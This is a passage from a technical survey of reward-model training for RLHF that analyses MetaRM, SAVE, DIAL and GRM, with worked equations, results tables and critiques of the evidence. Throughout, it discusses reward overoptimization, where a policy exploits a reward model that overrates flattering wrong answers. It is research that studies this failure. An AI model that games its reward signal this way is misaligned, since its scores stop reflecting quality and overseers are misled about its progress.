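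The evidence for the method is modest. In the team's plots of reward model features, chosen and rejected responses overlap less after contrastive training. This can't establish that the model ranks responses better, because the contrastive loss has no term that groups chosen responses together, and a reward head can rank two overlapping groups correctly if the feature difference within each pair points in the right direction. The team then trained policies with PPO without the KL penalty, which is a demanding test because the policy can move freely towards responses the reward model overrates. GPT-4, which acted as judge, slightly preferred the policy trained against the contrastive reward model.

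### Widening the gaps between scores

In *MetaRM*, the Fudan group's separate paper on the method, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled from the policy at successive points in reinforcement learning. Each time, they drew two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the two scores. The variance of that difference shrank as training went on. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart, and this motivates their method.

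Another possible cause is that the responses became more alike. Policy training usually makes a model's answers less varied, and if both answers to a prompt are now equally good, a perfect judge would also give them similar scores. The variance alone can't distinguish the two causes, so one would need an outside judge to assess how often the paired responses still differ in quality.

To restore the spread, Dou and colleagues define an objective on $k$ policy responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to one prompt:

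$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $s_i$, and the sum counts each pair of responses twice, once in each order. The objective rises as the score gaps widen. The method then borrows from *meta-learning*, which trains a model so that it performs well after a further update. Each training step has two parts:

1. Take a batch of policy samples and move the reward model's parameters in the direction that raises $\mathcal{J}$, giving temporary parameters $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta)$.
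2. Compute the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on labelled pairs at $\theta'$, and apply it to the original parameters: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$.

The absolute value in $\mathcal{J}$ removes any information about which response is better. With two responses, $\mathcal{J}$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(|r_1 - r_2|)$. If a good answer scores 3 and a bad one scores 2, $\mathcal{J}$ is 0.366, and it stays the same if the scores are swapped. If both score 2.5, $\mathcal{J}$ is 0.25. Increasing $\mathcal{J}$ on a single pair raises the higher score and lowers the other, so it reinforces the reward model's existing ranking whether or not that ranking is correct.

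In the earlier example, a flattering wrong answer outscored a correct one by 3 to 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the ascent step lowers the correctness weight from 2 to about 1.99 and raises the untrained flattery weight from 0.5 to 0.56, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 1 to 1.36.

### What the descent step keeps

MetaRM discards the ascent step and applies the update to the original weights. The labelled pairs in the example differ only in correctness, so the flattery weight returns to 0.5. The labelled loss limits the harm from $\mathcal{J}$, but it also limits what the policy samples can contribute.

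A first-order expansion gives the general effect of combining the two steps. If $\eta$ is small,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta)$$

Minimising this lowers the labelled loss and makes the dot product more negative. The dot product is negative when a step that widens the gaps between policy samples would also reduce the labelled loss. The objective therefore favours parameters for which spreading out the policy's scores also improves agreement with annotators. This is a sensible aim because it uses the labels to decide which kinds of spreading are acceptable.

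According to Dou and colleagues, a labelled pair receives a larger update when learning from it also widens the gaps, and a smaller one when the two goals conflict. The algorithm does the opposite for the reward head. If the labelled data contain the same two answers as in the example, the head's update from that pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(w\cdot\delta)$, so the update is small when the pair already fits the weights well.

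| Annotators preferred | Update factor at the original weights | Update factor after the ascent step |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| The flattering wrong answer | 0.269 | 0.204 |

The ascent step increases the wrong answer's lead. A label that contradicts this lead then fits worse and gets 9% more weight, while a label that agrees with it fits better and gets 24% less.

This isn't peculiar to the numbers. The gradient that MetaRM applies is approximately $\nabla\mathcal{L} + \eta H\nabla\mathcal{J}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the labelled loss. Compared with an ordinary training step, the extra term changes the spread by about

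$$-\,\alpha\eta\;\nabla\mathcal{J}^{\top} H\,\nabla\mathcal{J}$$

For a linear head on fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so this quantity can't be positive, and a MetaRM step on the head widens the gaps between policy samples no more than an ordinary step would. In the deeper layers the loss isn't convex, so the quantity can have either sign. If the algorithm as printed produces the wider gaps that Dou and colleagues report, it must do so mainly by changing the features or through effects that accumulate over many steps.

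Training the reward model to fit its labels even after a disturbance that exaggerates the differences between its scores might make it more robust, which is a better reason to trust MetaRM than the argument about spread. Similar methods in other areas of machine learning minimise the loss at nearby parameters chosen to increase it. But the paper doesn't test this interpretation. A comparison with random disturbances of the same size would show whether the policy samples contribute anything specific.

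### Four or five rounds of training

Dou and colleagues used Llama-2 7B. The dialogue experiments used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has 161,000 training comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness, and the summarisation experiments used Reddit posts. In each round they retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, with samples from the newest policy as the unlabelled data, and then ran PPO again.

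They judged 100 randomly chosen prompts per task. The table gives the percentage on which each round's policy beat the SFT model, with GPT-4's judgement listed first and human judgement second. The rest are ties and losses.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44 / 48 | 65 / 63 | 69 / 72 | 64 / 68 | – |
| Helpfulness | 39 / 44 | 62 / 65 | 73 / 69 | 67 / 65 | – |
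| Summarisation | 51 / 54 | 55 / 57 | 67 / 63 | 78 / 77 | 72 / 69 |

GPT-4 judged that the best MetaRM round won 54% of comparisons against plain PPO on harmlessness, 65% on helpfulness and 62% on summarisation, and lost 15%, 5% and 31%. Human judges preferred it in 58%, 67% and 54% of comparisons. These margins are far larger than those for RLP-UML. Even in summarisation, where the result is closest, 62 wins against 31 losses is more than three standard errors from an even split.

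The margins are harder to attribute to the ascent step. In the first round, the policy samples come from the same distribution as the labelled pairs, and Dou and colleagues report that the reward curve closely follows plain PPO's. Nearly all the advantage therefore appears in later rounds. The baselines are the SFT model, plain PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. There is no baseline that repeats the cycle of reward training and PPO but omits the ascent step. Extra rounds of PPO against an ordinary reward model might produce some of the same gain, at least until overoptimization begins. Dou and colleagues also pick the best MetaRM round before comparing it with the baselines, which slightly favours MetaRM.

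The instructions to GPT-4 are also odd, because they ask it to assess the "potential harm" of the responses in both dialogue and summarisation, rather than directly judge which summary was more accurate or which answer more helpful. The human judges considered quality, usefulness and harmlessness, and their agreement with GPT-4 makes this less worrying.

After the peak, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell in every task, by 5, 6 and 6 points, in round 4 for dialogue and round 5 for summarisation. With 100 prompts per round, each fall is less than one standard error, and together they come to about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would also produce some decline after the highest of several noisy results. But the training curves support a real decline. In the fourth dialogue round, the reward kept rising while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, began to fluctuate.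 Dou and colleagues infer that the reward may no longer be reliable by then. This pattern is overoptimization, which MetaRM at best delays.

The method also relies on outside judgements more than its training loss suggests. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still need GPT-4 or human evaluators to decide when to stop training. They can't use the reward model's own scores for this, because those scores were still rising when the win rate fell.

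### Why a wider spread isn't better accuracy

The MetaRM reward model was about as accurate as the ordinary one on held-out labelled pairs, with what Dou and colleagues call minor fluctuations. On policy samples, most of the ordinary model's score gaps fell between 0 and 0.2 on a scale normalised to 0–1, while MetaRM's gaps were spread more widely, with a lower peak. Neither result measures accuracy on the policy's responses, because the labelled pairs resemble the original training data and the score gaps aren't paired with judgements of which response was better.

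The size of the score gaps and the accuracy of the ordering can vary independently. If a reward model orders 56% of pairs of policy responses correctly, as Lang and colleagues' original model did by their simulated annotator's standard, doubling every score doesn't change that figure, but the 44% of pairs it gets wrong then mislead the policy twice as strongly. Normalising the gaps would hide a uniform doubling. If the researchers normalised each reward model's gaps separately, a single extreme gap could also push all the others towards zero, so the plot would compare the shapes of the gap distributions more than the sizes of the gaps.

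Spread does affect policy training, which is why it could raise the win rate even without any gain in accuracy. Doubling every score changes the PPO objective to

$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

which has the same best policy as halving the KL penalty. A policy that the penalty was holding back too much would improve, and one near the point of overoptimization would get worse sooner. Code that rescales rewards before training may cancel some of this. A fair comparison would tune the penalty separately for each reward model.

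Dou and colleagues could have made the missing measurement with little extra work, since they already had GPT-4 as a judge and thousands of policy samples. GPT-4 could have compared pairs of responses from rounds two and three, and they could have reported how often each reward model agreed with it. A rise in agreement would be direct evidence that the new score gaps reflect differences in quality.

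### Training on the reward model's own scores

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a separate group from the Fudan team) more directly tests what a reward model can learn from its own scores. Its method, SAVE, updates the reward model throughout policy training without any new labels. At each of 320 steps, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 32 prompts and the reward model scores them, for a total of about 164,000 responses.

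SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, a *value head*, which predicts from the prompt alone the average score that the current policy's responses will receive. This prediction, $V(x)$, serves as an anchor. Responses that score above it become positive examples, and responses below it become negative ones. SAVE drops any prompt whose responses all fall on one side. For positives $C$ and negatives $L$, the loss is

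$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\log\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y'\in C}e^{r(x,y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y\in L}e^{r(x,y)}}$$

With one response on each side, this reduces to two Bradley–Terry comparisons, in which the higher response beats the anchor and the anchor beats the lower response.

A filter removes responses that score too close to the anchor. At the start of training, it keeps only responses at least 1.1 points away. The threshold then falls until halfway through training, when the filter no longer removes anything. Unlike MetaRM, SAVE doesn't mix labelled pairs into these updates. The reward model's main layers have a very small learning rate, $10^{-7}$, which limits how far the model can move from what it learned from the labels.

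Like $\mathcal{J}$, this loss has no outside information about which response is better, and swapping the two responses' scores leaves it unchanged. But Wang and colleagues do measure accuracy, on six public benchmarks of response pairs. Their initial three-billion-parameter reward model averaged 76.0. After SAVE it averaged 77.3 with Qwen3-4B as the policy and 76.7 with Qwen2.5-3B. With Qwen3-4B it improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. With Qwen2.5-3B it lost 0.9 points on one benchmark, PPE Preference.

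One of their baselines comes close to optimising MetaRM's $\mathcal{J}$ directly. It uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to train the reward model to prefer its highest-scored response to each prompt over its lowest-scored one. Like $\mathcal{J}$, this loss improves whenever the gap between the two scores widens, whichever response is ahead. The reward model's average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 76.0 with one policy and 76.1 with the other, but accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.4 points on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style, and fell by 1.5 on JudgeBench, which contains complex real-world responses. The baseline has no labelled pairs to constrain it, so its result doesn't refute MetaRM, but it does show that widening a reward model's gaps can leave its average accuracy unchanged.

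Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to pairs with no real difference in quality. In their example, the prompt asks for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The responses "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" are both correct, and they score 7.469 and 7.719. Training on this pair as a comparison widens the gap between the scores, which the reward model can do only by relying on wording. SAVE puts both responses on the positive side because they score above the prompt's anchor of 5.375.

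SAVE's loss would bring the two scores closer together. If these are the only positive responses, the first term is smallest when they score equally, and its gradient raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. SAVE therefore widens the gap between responses on opposite sides of the anchor and narrows it between responses on the same side, whereas maximising spread would widen both gaps.

The anchor's position strongly affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned value with the mean score of each group of responses, average accuracy fell to 69.0 and 68.6. A likely reason is that a group's own mean always has some responses above it and some below, unless all the scores are identical, so the loss pushes some responses down even if every answer is correct. A value predicted from the prompt can be above or below every score in the group, in which case SAVE skips that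 prompt.

The usual explanation for why training on its own scores can make a reward model more accurate is that its confident judgements are more often right than its close calls. Training on the confident ones strengthens the features behind them, which then helps the model get some of the close calls right. This depends on its errors being scattered rather than systematic. If the reward model confidently overrates flattery, flattering responses will score above the anchor, and SAVE will push their scores higher. The benchmarks can't rule this out, because their response pairs are fixed and didn't come from the policy trained against the reward model.

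The improved reward model produced a somewhat better policy. With Qwen3-4B, a policy trained from scratch against it won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for response length, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained against the original. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the comparisons, and Wang and colleagues note that they did not use human evaluation or test larger models.

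They also tested whether the policy producing the samples has to keep changing. Freezing it lowered average accuracy from 77.3 to 76.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 76.7 to 76.4 for Qwen2.5-3B. Changing only the learning rates also moved the Qwen2.5-3B average by 0.3 points, so the evidence for fresh policy samples comes mainly from the Qwen3-4B run, where about two-thirds of the gap comes from JudgeBench. Continued training on static labelled comparisons reached 76.4, close to the 76.5 SAVE achieved with a frozen policy.

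## Making labelled and unlabelled responses share one feature space

MetaRM and SAVE both train on the reward model's scores for policy samples. DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language) instead trains the features until unlabelled responses look like labelled ones. If the two sets fill the same region of feature space, a reward head that ranks the labelled responses well may also rank the unlabelled ones well. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (ICLR workshop, 2025), Wu and Choudhury found that DIAL beat an ordinary reward model in four transfer tests on Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. Most of their tests kept the mix of good and bad responses the same in both sets, but an improving policy changes that mix.

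### The critic and the distance it estimates

DIAL takes labelled pairs from a *source domain*, such as English text, and unlabelled prompts and responses from a *target domain*, such as Korean text. In policy training, the source would be the original comparisons and the target would be policy samples.

Two heads read the same features. The reward head is the usual linear layer. The *critic* is a small network that turns the features into a single number, and DIAL trains it to give higher numbers to labelled responses than to target ones. The gap between its two averages estimates the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other:

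$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[f(z)]$$

Here $f$ ranges over functions whose output changes by at most one unit per unit of movement in feature space. If every labelled response sits at 0 on a line and every target response at 5, the distance is 5, and it falls to 3 if training moves the target responses to 3. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the two sets don't overlap, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

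Without the limit on slope, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its output. DIAL enforces the limit with a *gradient penalty*, $(\|\nabla d\| - 1)^2$, where $d$ is the critic's output. It computes the penalty at labelled features, target features and random points between them. Where the critic's slope is 3, the penalty is 4.

Each iteration then alternates between three updates:

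1. With the language model frozen, train the critic to widen the gap between its averages for the two sets, subject to the gradient penalty.
2. With the critic frozen, adjust the language model to shrink that gap.
3. Train the reward head and the language model with the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs.

Mapping every response to the same features would bring the distance to zero, but the Bradley–Terry loss would then stay at 0.693. Wu and Choudhury weight the distance by 0.01, so a distance of 10 adds only 0.1 to the loss.

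### Four transfers on Gemma-2b

The table compares DIAL with three reward models. One is trained on the source pairs alone, one also learns to predict the target text, and one is trained on labelled target pairs, which the other methods don't use. The first three rows give preference accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and human grades. Some entries in the first two rows are averages of rounded figures.

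| Transfer | Ordinary | Next-token prediction | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Clean to noisy text | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten examples to full data | 0.845 | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Short fragments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first two transfers use the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs a preferred and a less preferred answer to a question on Reddit. Wu and Choudhury took three forums (legal advice, science questions and simple explanations), with 13,000 to 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples each. For the first transfer, they translated the posts by machine. DIAL improved accuracy by 2 to 8 points in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The exception was Chinese explanations, where the ordinary model already matched the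 one trained on target labels. For the second transfer, they used a language model to rewrite the posts in formal English for the labelled set, and tested on the original posts.

These conditions favor DIAL. Translation and rewriting keep most of what a post says, so features that are similar for a post and its translation would align the two domains and carry each label across correctly. Each pair in both domains also has one preferred and one rejected answer, so the classes are evenly split. Two-dimensional plots of the features fit this explanation. Ordinary training left the good and bad Korean answers mixed together, while DIAL grouped each kind with its English counterpart.

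In the third transfer, the labelled and unlabelled examples both come from CValues, a safety dataset. The reward model was trained on ten labelled and 130,000 unlabelled examples and tested on 7,500. Wu and Choudhury ran this with three different sets of ten labelled examples. DIAL gained 10 and 9 points on two of the sets, but its 3-point gain on the other was smaller than the standard error of 4 points.

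The essay transfer most resembles the shift in a policy's outputs, because the target texts were whole essays of 200 to 600 words, much longer than the labelled texts, which were fragments of student arguments of 10 to 100 words. DIAL closed only 14% of the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on target labels. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the two tasks differ too much for the features to align easily.

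### Training on the target text instead

The next-token baseline trains the reward model on the labelled pairs while also training it to predict the target prompts and responses token by token. It is adapted from UDALM, a 2021 method that used masked prediction.

The baseline beat the ordinary reward model in only five of the 15 accuracy tests in the first three transfers, tying one and losing nine. It did worst with ten labelled examples, scoring 0.76, 0.72 and 0.72 against the ordinary model's 0.82, 0.86 and 0.85. On the essays, though, it raised the rank correlation from 0.508 to 0.558, tying with DIAL.

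Wu and Choudhury think the baseline gained nothing on noisy text because Gemma had already trained on plenty of it. The ten-example result probably has a different cause. With 130,000 texts to predict and only ten examples to rank, the text loss can reshape the features for predicting wording, and the labels do little to prevent this. DIAL has the same imbalance, but its extra loss pulls the features of the target responses towards those of the labelled ones, while next-token prediction doesn't use the labelled responses.

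Target text can be more useful when someone has already selected it for quality. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) adapted Llama-3.1-8B from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. A language model judge preferred its news summaries to the human reference 36% of the time after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, and 55% after fine-tuning on news summaries. Fine-tuning on summaries written by a larger model raised this to 83%. Training on the larger model's preferences also made outputs much less varied. Policy samples have no human reference and don't come from a better writer, so they can't be expected to give similar gains.

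### More data, spurious cues and a moving policy

Wu and Choudhury also varied the mix of data on the Korean legal questions while holding the total number of examples fixed. Accuracy peaked at about 60% labelled and 40% unlabelled target examples. They had predicted a peak by assuming that the error on labelled data shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_S}$ and the error in estimating the distance as $1/\sqrt{N_S} + 1/\sqrt{N_T}$. If the constants are equal, the total error is smallest when $N_S/N_T = 2^{2/3}$, a labelled share of 61%. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the theory doesn't require the constants to be equal. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of example cost the same, but policy samples are far cheaper than comparisons. In a second experiment, a reward model with labelled target data started ahead of DIAL, but DIAL caught up as the amount of data grew.

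Another experiment tested whether DIAL discards cues that work only in the labelled domain. The reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the labelled examples, the four matching foods always came from one category, such as fruit, so the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" was always correct. In the target domain, the matching foods came from another category. DIAL beat the ordinary model in all 20 combinations of categories tested, with an average accuracy of 0.559 compared with 0.318. Guessing would give 0.2.

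The experiment closest to policy training used XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous. A model should answer some of them, such as how to kill a Python process, and refuse others. Wu and Choudhury trained a small Gemma model with PPO on 227 prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, they sampled one response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to the new responses. Another language model judged whether each response complied or refused, and they used its judgments as the gold reward. Their plots over three seeds show gold reward rising faster with DIAL and ending higher on held-out prompts.

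This is direct evidence that DIAL can help with policy samples, but the cause of the improvement is uncertain. The reward model in the DIAL runs had extra training after every epoch, and no control run gave the same extra training on the labelled pairs alone. The DIAL runs also needed a decaying learning rate for stability, although Wu and Choudhury report that the same schedule didn't help the baseline. Since the gold reward depends only on a choice between complying and refusing, a policy has few ways to exploit the reward model.

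### What the bound on target error assumes

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a bound. They define a reward model's error as the average of $\sigma(r(x,y_{\text{loss}}) - r(x,y_{\text{win}}))$, the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the wrong choice. If the reward changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between inputs, they claim that

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + 2K L_\sigma W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T), \qquad L_\sigma = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

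where $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors on the source and target, and $L_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. With $K = 2$ and a distance of 0.1, the target error would exceed the source error by at most 0.1. They conclude that minimising the labelled loss and the distance together bounds the target error.

The distance in this formula is between distributions of prompts and responses, which the data fix before training starts. DIAL shrinks the distance between their features. A version of the bound for features needs another term. Xian, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking*, state the known result for classifying items into two classes:

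$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \mathcal{R}_S + 2L\,W_1(\mu^Z_S,\mu^Z_T) + \lambda^*_g$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_S$ and $\mathcal{R}_T$ are error rates, $L$ limits the slope of the head and $\mu^Z$ is a distribution of features. The last term, $\lambda^*_g$, is the lowest total error that any single head could achieve on the two sets using those features. Unlabelled data can't reveal it, and changing the features can increase it.

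Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which aligning the two sets raises the lowest combined error of any single rule from zero to its maximum. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the good ones lie above −0.5. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the good ones lie below 1.5. A rule that accepts everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on both sets. Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point makes the sets match perfectly, with both filling the interval from 0 to 1, but the good source points are then in the upper half and the good target points in the lower half. Any rule is therefore wrong about each position in exactly one of the two sets, so the two error rates always sum to 1. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar risk in their food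 task, where the features could align fruit with vegetables and keep the wrong rule.

The bound also assumes one true reward function for both domains, but it can fail even when that assumption holds. Suppose responses lie on a line. The labelled pair is at 0 and 1, and people prefer the response at 1. The target pair is at 0.01 and 1.01, and people prefer the response at 0.01. A single reward function can produce both preferences. A reward model that scores each response at twice its position has $K = 2$, an error of 0.119 on the labelled pair and an error of 0.881 on the target pair. But the two sets are only 0.01 apart, so the theorem's upper bound on the target error is 0.129.

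The proof fails because it averages over responses one at a time, but the error depends on which response in a pair wins. The theorem therefore requires that similar responses have similar true rewards. Xian and colleagues include such an assumption in their bound for ranking. It is a strong assumption for text, where one wrong digit can turn a safe dose into a dangerous one.

Training can also reduce DIAL's loss by shrinking the features, without making the labelled and unlabelled responses any harder to tell apart. Dividing every feature by ten cuts the distance between the two sets tenfold, and a reward head with weights ten times as large restores the same scores. In a bound on features, the head's larger slope would cancel the apparent gain, but DIAL's loss has no term for that slope.

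### When the policy improves

Distribution matching is attractive for policy training because it could prevent errors like the one in the earlier example, where an untrained weight on flattery let a wrong answer beat a correct one. If flattery is always zero in the labelled responses, matching the distributions forces the flattery feature towards zero in the policy samples too. The wrong answer then scores 0 and loses. As with the multi-view loss, any such gain would come from reducing feature coverage.

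But correctness shifts too, because training is supposed to raise it. Suppose 50% of the labelled responses are good and 90% of the policy samples are, and the two sets have identical feature distributions. Any rule that uses only the features to call responses good or bad must then call the same share $q$ good in both sets. If a share $p$ is really good, the rule is wrong on at least $|p-q|$ of the responses. The two error rates therefore satisfy

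$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge |0.5 - q| + |0.9 - q| \ge 0.4$$

A rule with no errors on the labelled responses has $q = 0.5$ and misjudges at least 40% of the policy samples. Zhao and colleagues first proved a limit of this kind for domain adaptation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their version gives a limit of only about 0.07 for these shares. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the sharper form for predictions about two groups of people in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call methods that match features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when the shares differ.

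The limit is weaker when the matching is imperfect. If the share that a rule calls good can differ by up to 0.3 between the two sets, the errors must sum to at least 0.1. With a weight of 0.01, DIAL probably leaves the distributions far from identical. The language model also can't easily give good policy samples features like those of bad labelled responses, because it would have to distinguish these samples from similar good labelled responses.

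However, the labelled loss doesn't directly resist such a move, since it isn't computed on the policy samples. Zhao and colleagues saw the likely result when they used a similar method to train a model to recognise handwritten and photographed digits, with different shares of each digit in the source and target sets. Accuracy on the target set peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source set kept rising. A developer would need some labelled policy samples to notice the peak.

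### From single responses to pairs

The 0.4 limit applies to judging responses as good or bad, whereas a reward model only has to rank them. Xian and colleagues note that the findings of Zhao and colleagues don't directly apply to ranking, and leave open whether ranking has a similar limit.

The limit does not apply to comparisons between responses in the same set. Suppose each response's feature is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both sets. Bad responses fill the lower half of this range in the labelled set and the lowest tenth in the policy samples. A reward that rises with this number ranks every good response above every bad one within each set, even though the two feature distributions are identical.

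Coarser features reintroduce errors. Suppose the features only distinguish an upper half from a lower half. At best, the lower half contains all the bad policy samples and four in nine of the good ones. The reward model then ties on 44% of good–bad pairs. It also gives different scores to the two responses in 49% of good–good pairs, so PPO would train the policy on differences that don't matter.

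Even with the finer features, a good policy sample would score below a bad labelled response 18% of the time. Identical feature distributions also give both sets the same average score, so if DIAL re-adapted the reward model perfectly after every epoch, the average reward would never reflect improvements in the policy. PPO could still learn from the differences among current responses, but developers couldn't use the average reward to follow progress, and the KL penalty would grow with no rise in reward to offset it.

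DIAL's critic is also weak for ranking because it processes one response at a time. Xian and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of lists. One set contains (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the other contains (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6). The sets contain the same individual numbers but have no list in common. They built a critic that processes whole lists and tested it on search results, moving from general web passages to news and two biomedical collections. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures the ranking quality of the top ten results and has a maximum of 1.

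| Target | No adaptation | Matching single items | Matching lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| COVID-19 research | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.841 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.554 | 0.534 | 0.571 |

Matching single items did worse than no adaptation on the two biomedical collections, while matching lists helped on all three collections. The equivalent for a reward model would be a critic that reads two responses to the same prompt together.

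Another fix is to reweight the labelled responses before matching so that both sets have the same share of good responses. If 90% of policy samples are good and 50% of labelled responses are, weighting the good labelled responses by 1.8 and the bad ones by 0.2 does this, and the 0.4 limit falls to zero. Having people judge about 400 policy samples would estimate the 90% figure with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. It is harder to tell which labelled responses are good, because preference data record only which response won. Annotators would have to judge some of those responses again on an absolute scale.

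## Predicting text as an extra training task for reward models

Unlike DIAL, which needs a critic to compare labelled responses with unlabelled ones, text prediction needs only the text. The reward model learns both to rank the labelled pairs and to predict hidden or upcoming tokens. Two methods of this kind, GRM and GRAM, made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar test sets, and policies trained against those reward models performed better. Neither method trained on samples from the policy. GRM got much of its gain from ordinary web text, so the benefit may come mostly from preserving what the language model had already learned.

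### What text prediction does to the features

With a linear head, each step on the Bradley–Terry loss moves the features of the chosen and rejected responses apart along a single direction, $w$. The gradient with respect to the chosen response's features is $-(1-\sigma(w\cdot\delta))\,w$, and the rejected response's gradient has the opposite sign. Developers attach a new head to an existing language model, so $w$ starts out random and the first steps pull the pretrained features in an arbitrary direction. All texts pass through the same network, so the change also affects text that nobody has compared. Ananya Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that this kind of distortion can make a fine-tuned model worse on unfamiliar data.

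Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, saw the same effect in reward models. They trained on 8,000 comparisons, once with the language model frozen and once with all its weights trainable. Full training raised accuracy on similar held-out pairs from 62.2% to 66.1%. But it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data. With 40,000 comparisons or more, full training did better on both.

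Text prediction can limit the distortion because it requires more information in the features than predicting a single score does. The language-model head compares the features with a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary, so two passages that continue differently need different features. Training on new text with the same loss can also extend the features to topics and phrasing missing from the labelled responses.

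The text-prediction loss preserves only differences that affect what comes next. A sentence that gives a dose as 5 mg and one that gives it as 50 mg may continue in the same way, so the loss does little to keep their features distinct. Reward models also usually compute the score from the features at the response's last token, which has no next token to predict. The loss then affects those features only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share.

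### An earlier use in sentiment classification

The idea comes from work on adapting classifiers to new kinds of text. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, used it to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They had labelled reviews of one product type, such as books, and unlabelled reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. They started from BERT, a model that Google had pretrained by masked prediction, and continued that pretraining on the unlabelled reviews. Then they trained on both tasks at once:

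$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the labelled share of each batch. Each batch had eight times as many unlabelled reviews as labelled ones, so $\lambda$ was 1/9 and most of the weight went to text prediction.

Over 12 pairs of product types, average accuracy was 89.9% with the labelled reviews alone, 90.8% with the extra pretraining and 91.7% with the mixed loss. Adversarial training, a relative of DIAL's critic, reached only 87.7% and was unstable. Karouzos and colleagues also report that the mixed loss, which uses no labels from the new product type, works as a signal for when to stop training. Policy training needs such a signal too. But these reviews were evenly split between positive and negative in every product type, and the reviewers weren't writing to please the classifier.

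### Keeping the language-model head

Yang and colleagues call their method GRM, for Generalizable Reward Model. It keeps the language-model head alongside the reward head, so that both read the same features, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ by default. They tried three text losses. In each, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language-model head gives to a whole response, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant of 0.1. The simplest, which they call SFT regularisation, raises the probability of the chosen response:

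$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)$$

Another raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

The third is the DPO loss. It has the same form, but divides each probability by the one that the original language model gives.

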